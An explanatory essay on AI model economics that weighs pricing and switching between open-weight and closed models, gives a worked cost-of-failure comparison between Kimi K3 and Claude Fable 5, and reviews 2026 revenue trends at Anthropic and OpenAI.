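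Some buyers even chose closed models that cost more and scored lower than an available open model. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching in all such cases would have saved buyers about $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. They extrapolated that total from OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of the market, and assumed that the benchmarks measure what buyers need. They suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand or distrust of foreign suppliers may explain the buyers' choices, but their data can't separate these reasons.

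Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers suggests that running open models is often a bigger problem than how well they perform. Among developers, 27% named the cost of computing infrastructure as a difficulty in using open models, 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance, and 17% said the models didn't perform well enough. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to be used in a finished product.

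The best evidence that equal capability isn't enough to make AI models a commodity comes from OpenRouter, where 16 companies hosted the same open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3. Demirer and colleagues found large price differences between hosts of the same model. Faster hosts charged more, but other differences in service had no clear link to price.

Buyers also responded only moderately when a host changed its price. The estimated elasticity was −1.11, so a 10% price cut would gain a host about 12% more traffic. In a pure commodity market, a seller that undercut its rivals would win almost all the business it could handle. The estimate reflects day-to-day changes, and buyers may respond more over several months. OpenRouter also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response may not come from buyers.

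Competition between hosts makes the open-model part of the market more like a commodity market than the rest. Weighted by use, hosts' prices for open models changed in 10.5% of weeks, while closed models' prices changed in 0.9%.

Companies don't often change supplier, even though it may take only two lines of code, as Dubach pointed out. In Demirer and colleagues' data from Microsoft's cloud service, just over half of customers used a single model in any given month in mid-2025, and most of the others sent nearly all their work to one model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenRouter's users moved to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one, with little visible effect on the use of other companies' models.

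MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes researchers' surprise that old models kept many of their users even on OpenRouter, where switching is particularly easy. Users may stay because testing a new model is expensive, because they have built their applications around the old one, or because they prefer it.

But customers don't stay loyal to a model for long. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed that February. xAI gained a large share within weeks of releasing a cheap coding model in August. Customers do switch, but often not for a slightly better score or a slightly lower price.

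### When is a model good enough?

In *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), the AI researcher Colin Raffel suggests that weaker models may already be good enough for many tasks, and compares language models to airliners. He writes that Boeing developed the 747 almost as a side project in the 1960s, while it concentrated on a supersonic airliner. Planes had been getting faster for years, and many people expected this to continue. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic flight wasn't worth the extra cost and noise.

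Raffel wonders whether language models will follow the same path, since training costs are rising steeply and many uses don't require much more ability. Someone who wants a taco recipe, for example, doesn't need a model that can settle an open mathematical conjecture.

The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable to fix a small display bug. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, used a great deal of compute, and ended up changing two lines of code. Raffel thinks that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and that the extra ability mainly let the user be lazy.

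Using the stronger model can still save money, because someone has to build the tools for the weaker one, and an hour of an engineer's time can cost more than many runs of the stronger model. Raffel's argument therefore works best for jobs that a company repeats thousands of times, since it has to build the tools only once. For an unusual job, a model that can work out its own method may be cheaper.

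Buyers' behaviour in late 2025 fits the idea that many tasks need only moderate ability. The best model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7 on the Intelligence Index, but about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less. Demirer and colleagues found that the models people used for programming scored 0.51 on average, compared with 0.32 for translation. Legal work had the lowest average price of any category, at 16 cents per million input tokens, so a field's importance doesn't reliably predict what its users will pay.

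Some companies that build products on these models say the same. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), Dhruv Amin of the app-building company Anything likens using frontier models for every task to "chartering a jet to cross the street". The head of DevRev, which makes customer-support software, reports that open-weight and frontier models had almost the same accuracy in a test of ordinary business tasks. DevRev designed that test, and both companies would benefit from cheaper models.

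Even frontier models aren't yet good enough for harder work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An employer who needs such work done still has a reason to pay for a better model, unlike a traveller in 1970, who could already cross the Atlantic.

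### The break-even cost of a failure

Whether a costlier model is worth its price depends largely on how much human time a failure wastes. Write p for the price of one attempt, f for the chance that it fails, and H for the cost of the time someone spends finding and repairing the failure. The expected cost of a task is then:

p + f × H

Two models cost the same overall when the cost of a failure, H, equals the difference in their prices divided by the difference in their failure rates. If H is higher, the more reliable model costs less overall.

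In Mozilla's report, Kimi K3 scored 81.2 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6 on FrontierSWE, a test of real software problems, and K3's price was about 30% of Fable's. As a rough example, suppose that these scores are success rates, that an attempt costs $2.00 with Fable and $0.60 with K3, and that an engineer's time costs $1 a minute. K3 then fails 18.8% of the time and Fable 13.4%. K3 saves $1.40 per attempt, so Fable is cheaper overall only if a failure costs more than $1.40 / 0.054, or about $26, which is 26 minutes of the engineer's time.

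| Time lost to each failure | Expected cost with K3 | Expected cost with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.60 | $2.00 |
| 5 minutes | $1.54 | $2.67 |
| 26 minutes | $5.49 | $5.48 |
| 1 hour | $11.88 | $10.04 |
| 4 hours | $45.72 | $34.16 |

K3 is the better choice for a script that its user will run and correct immediately, while Fable is better for a change whose mistakes could take an afternoon to fix. The choice also depends on the gap in reliability: if the failure rates were only two percentage points apart, the break-even cost would rise from $26 to $70.

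The figures are only illustrative, because developers ran most of the tests themselves and list prices per token don't show how many tokens each model needs. The example also assumes that someone notices the failure. A mistake that reaches customers can cost far more than the time needed to correct it.

A company whose automatic tests catch every failure can also combine the two models, trying K3 first and sending only the failed tasks to Fable. The average cost is $0.60 + 0.188 × $2.00, or about $0.98, less than half the cost of using Fable for everything. Large companies have begun to sell software that chooses between models. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) describes a Google agent that picks Gemini or Claude for each job based on quality and cost, and a small Microsoft model that directs requests to other models. Customers who let software choose have less reason to be loyal to any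 one developer.

### How a trailing model limits the leader's price

The same calculation gives the most the leader can charge. A buyer who loses an hour to each failure saves 0.054 × $60, or $3.24, per task because Fable fails less often, so that buyer would pay up to $3.84 for Fable while K3 costs $0.60. A buyer who loses only five minutes would pay up to $0.87. If K3's price fell by 30 cents, both limits would fall by 30 cents, even if neither buyer used K3.

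If Anthropic's model and K3 failed equally often, Anthropic could no longer charge more for reliability. It could still charge a premium over K3's price, but only as much as customers would pay for its products, support or brand.

The difference between buyers also explains why closed developers offer several models at different prices. *How should AI be priced?*, an analysis from the Toulouse School of Economics, models a market in which an open competitor attracts the customers who gain least from a better product, while those who gain most stay with the leader. The leader's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between. Village's data show a similar pattern, with closed developers releasing cheap new models after each open-weight success. They might have released these models anyway, but open models can strongly affect prices even with a small share of the market, as Patience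 also argues.

How long this limit lasts depends on open-weight developers. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in an open model's list price. Other hosts can undercut a developer that raises its prices, but only on models whose weights the developer has already released.

Developers of open models also need a reason to keep releasing them. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must expect to gain later. If they stopped publishing new weights, the existing weights would still limit the price of older capabilities, but the leading labs could charge more for new capabilities.

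### What the revenue figures show

Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Patience reports revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth therefore fell from about 147% to a little over 45%, and the dollar increase fell from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. Anthropic told investors that it had made an adjusted profit in the third quarter, but Nolan reports an operating loss.

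If a company triples its revenue in six months, most of its customers don't regard its product as interchangeable with much cheaper ones. The slowdown may be an early sign of competition from open-weight models, which were spreading quickly at the same time. But growth would probably have slowed even without those models, because hardly any company could keep growing by 147% a quarter.

OpenAI's revenue growth seems to have stopped. According to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its expectations. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, and that insiders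 blame the pause on customers not increasing their spending.

Annualized revenue is a rough measure because it projects sales from a short period over a full year, and companies count sales differently. OpenAI's projection combines subscription income with a forecast of how much customers will use its products. Two months are also too short to establish a trend, and OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly.

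Open-weight models have taken a large share of the traffic on some services. Gillin reports that their share of tokens on a gateway run by the software company Vercel rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. That month, they held eight of the top ten places on OpenRouter. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts their share of OpenRouter's classified tokens at 69.1%. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

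Such shares can fall again. Open models' share on OpenRouter dropped to 25% by December 2025 from a peak of 45% in August, according to charts by Demirer and colleagues, although they describe the share in their introduction as consistently below 30%. Developers who use these gateways can also switch models unusually easily, so their choices are probably a poor guide to those of large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

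Token share is also a poor measure of revenue share. If open models still cost about a sixth as much per token as closed ones, a 69% share of tokens would bring in only about 27% of the revenue. That would still be much more than the 4% that Nagle and Yue found in 2025. Interconnects predicts that both kinds of business will do well. It expects a few frontier companies to dominate their market, as cloud providers do today, and open models to create more value overall, but with that value spread across many companies.

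### Why revenue can't measure the capability lead

OpenAI's revenue was flat, but its models had not necessarily fallen behind. In November, Epoch AI described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the top two models on its capability index. But several early testers said publicly that they disliked GPT-6.2, and one recommended Claude Opus 5.5 over it for coding. Anthropic's success may be due as much to Claude Code, its programming tool, as to the model inside it.

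Companies with equally capable models could also earn very different amounts because of distribution. Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026 and presents it as a frontier model, but Patience points out that Meta has no cloud business or business sales force to sell it through. Google can offer its models to customers who already use its cloud. Revenue can depend on a few large contracts as well. Two customers provided about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and losing either would reduce its revenue sharply even if its models were as good as before.

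Shortages of computing power can distort revenue in both directions. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than half of its revenue. A company without enough chips can't serve every customer, so its sales may level off while demand is still rising. Scarcity can also keep prices high even when rival products are interchangeable, as it does for wheat after a bad harvest.

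Prices for particular tasks would be better evidence than total revenue. If customers keep paying Anthropic more for tasks on which an open-weight model is just as reliable, they must be paying for something other than capability. If they stop paying more for those tasks but still do for harder ones, they are paying for Anthropic's lead in capability. Companies rarely publish prices and failure rates for the same tasks, so outsiders can't yet make this comparison for most of the market.
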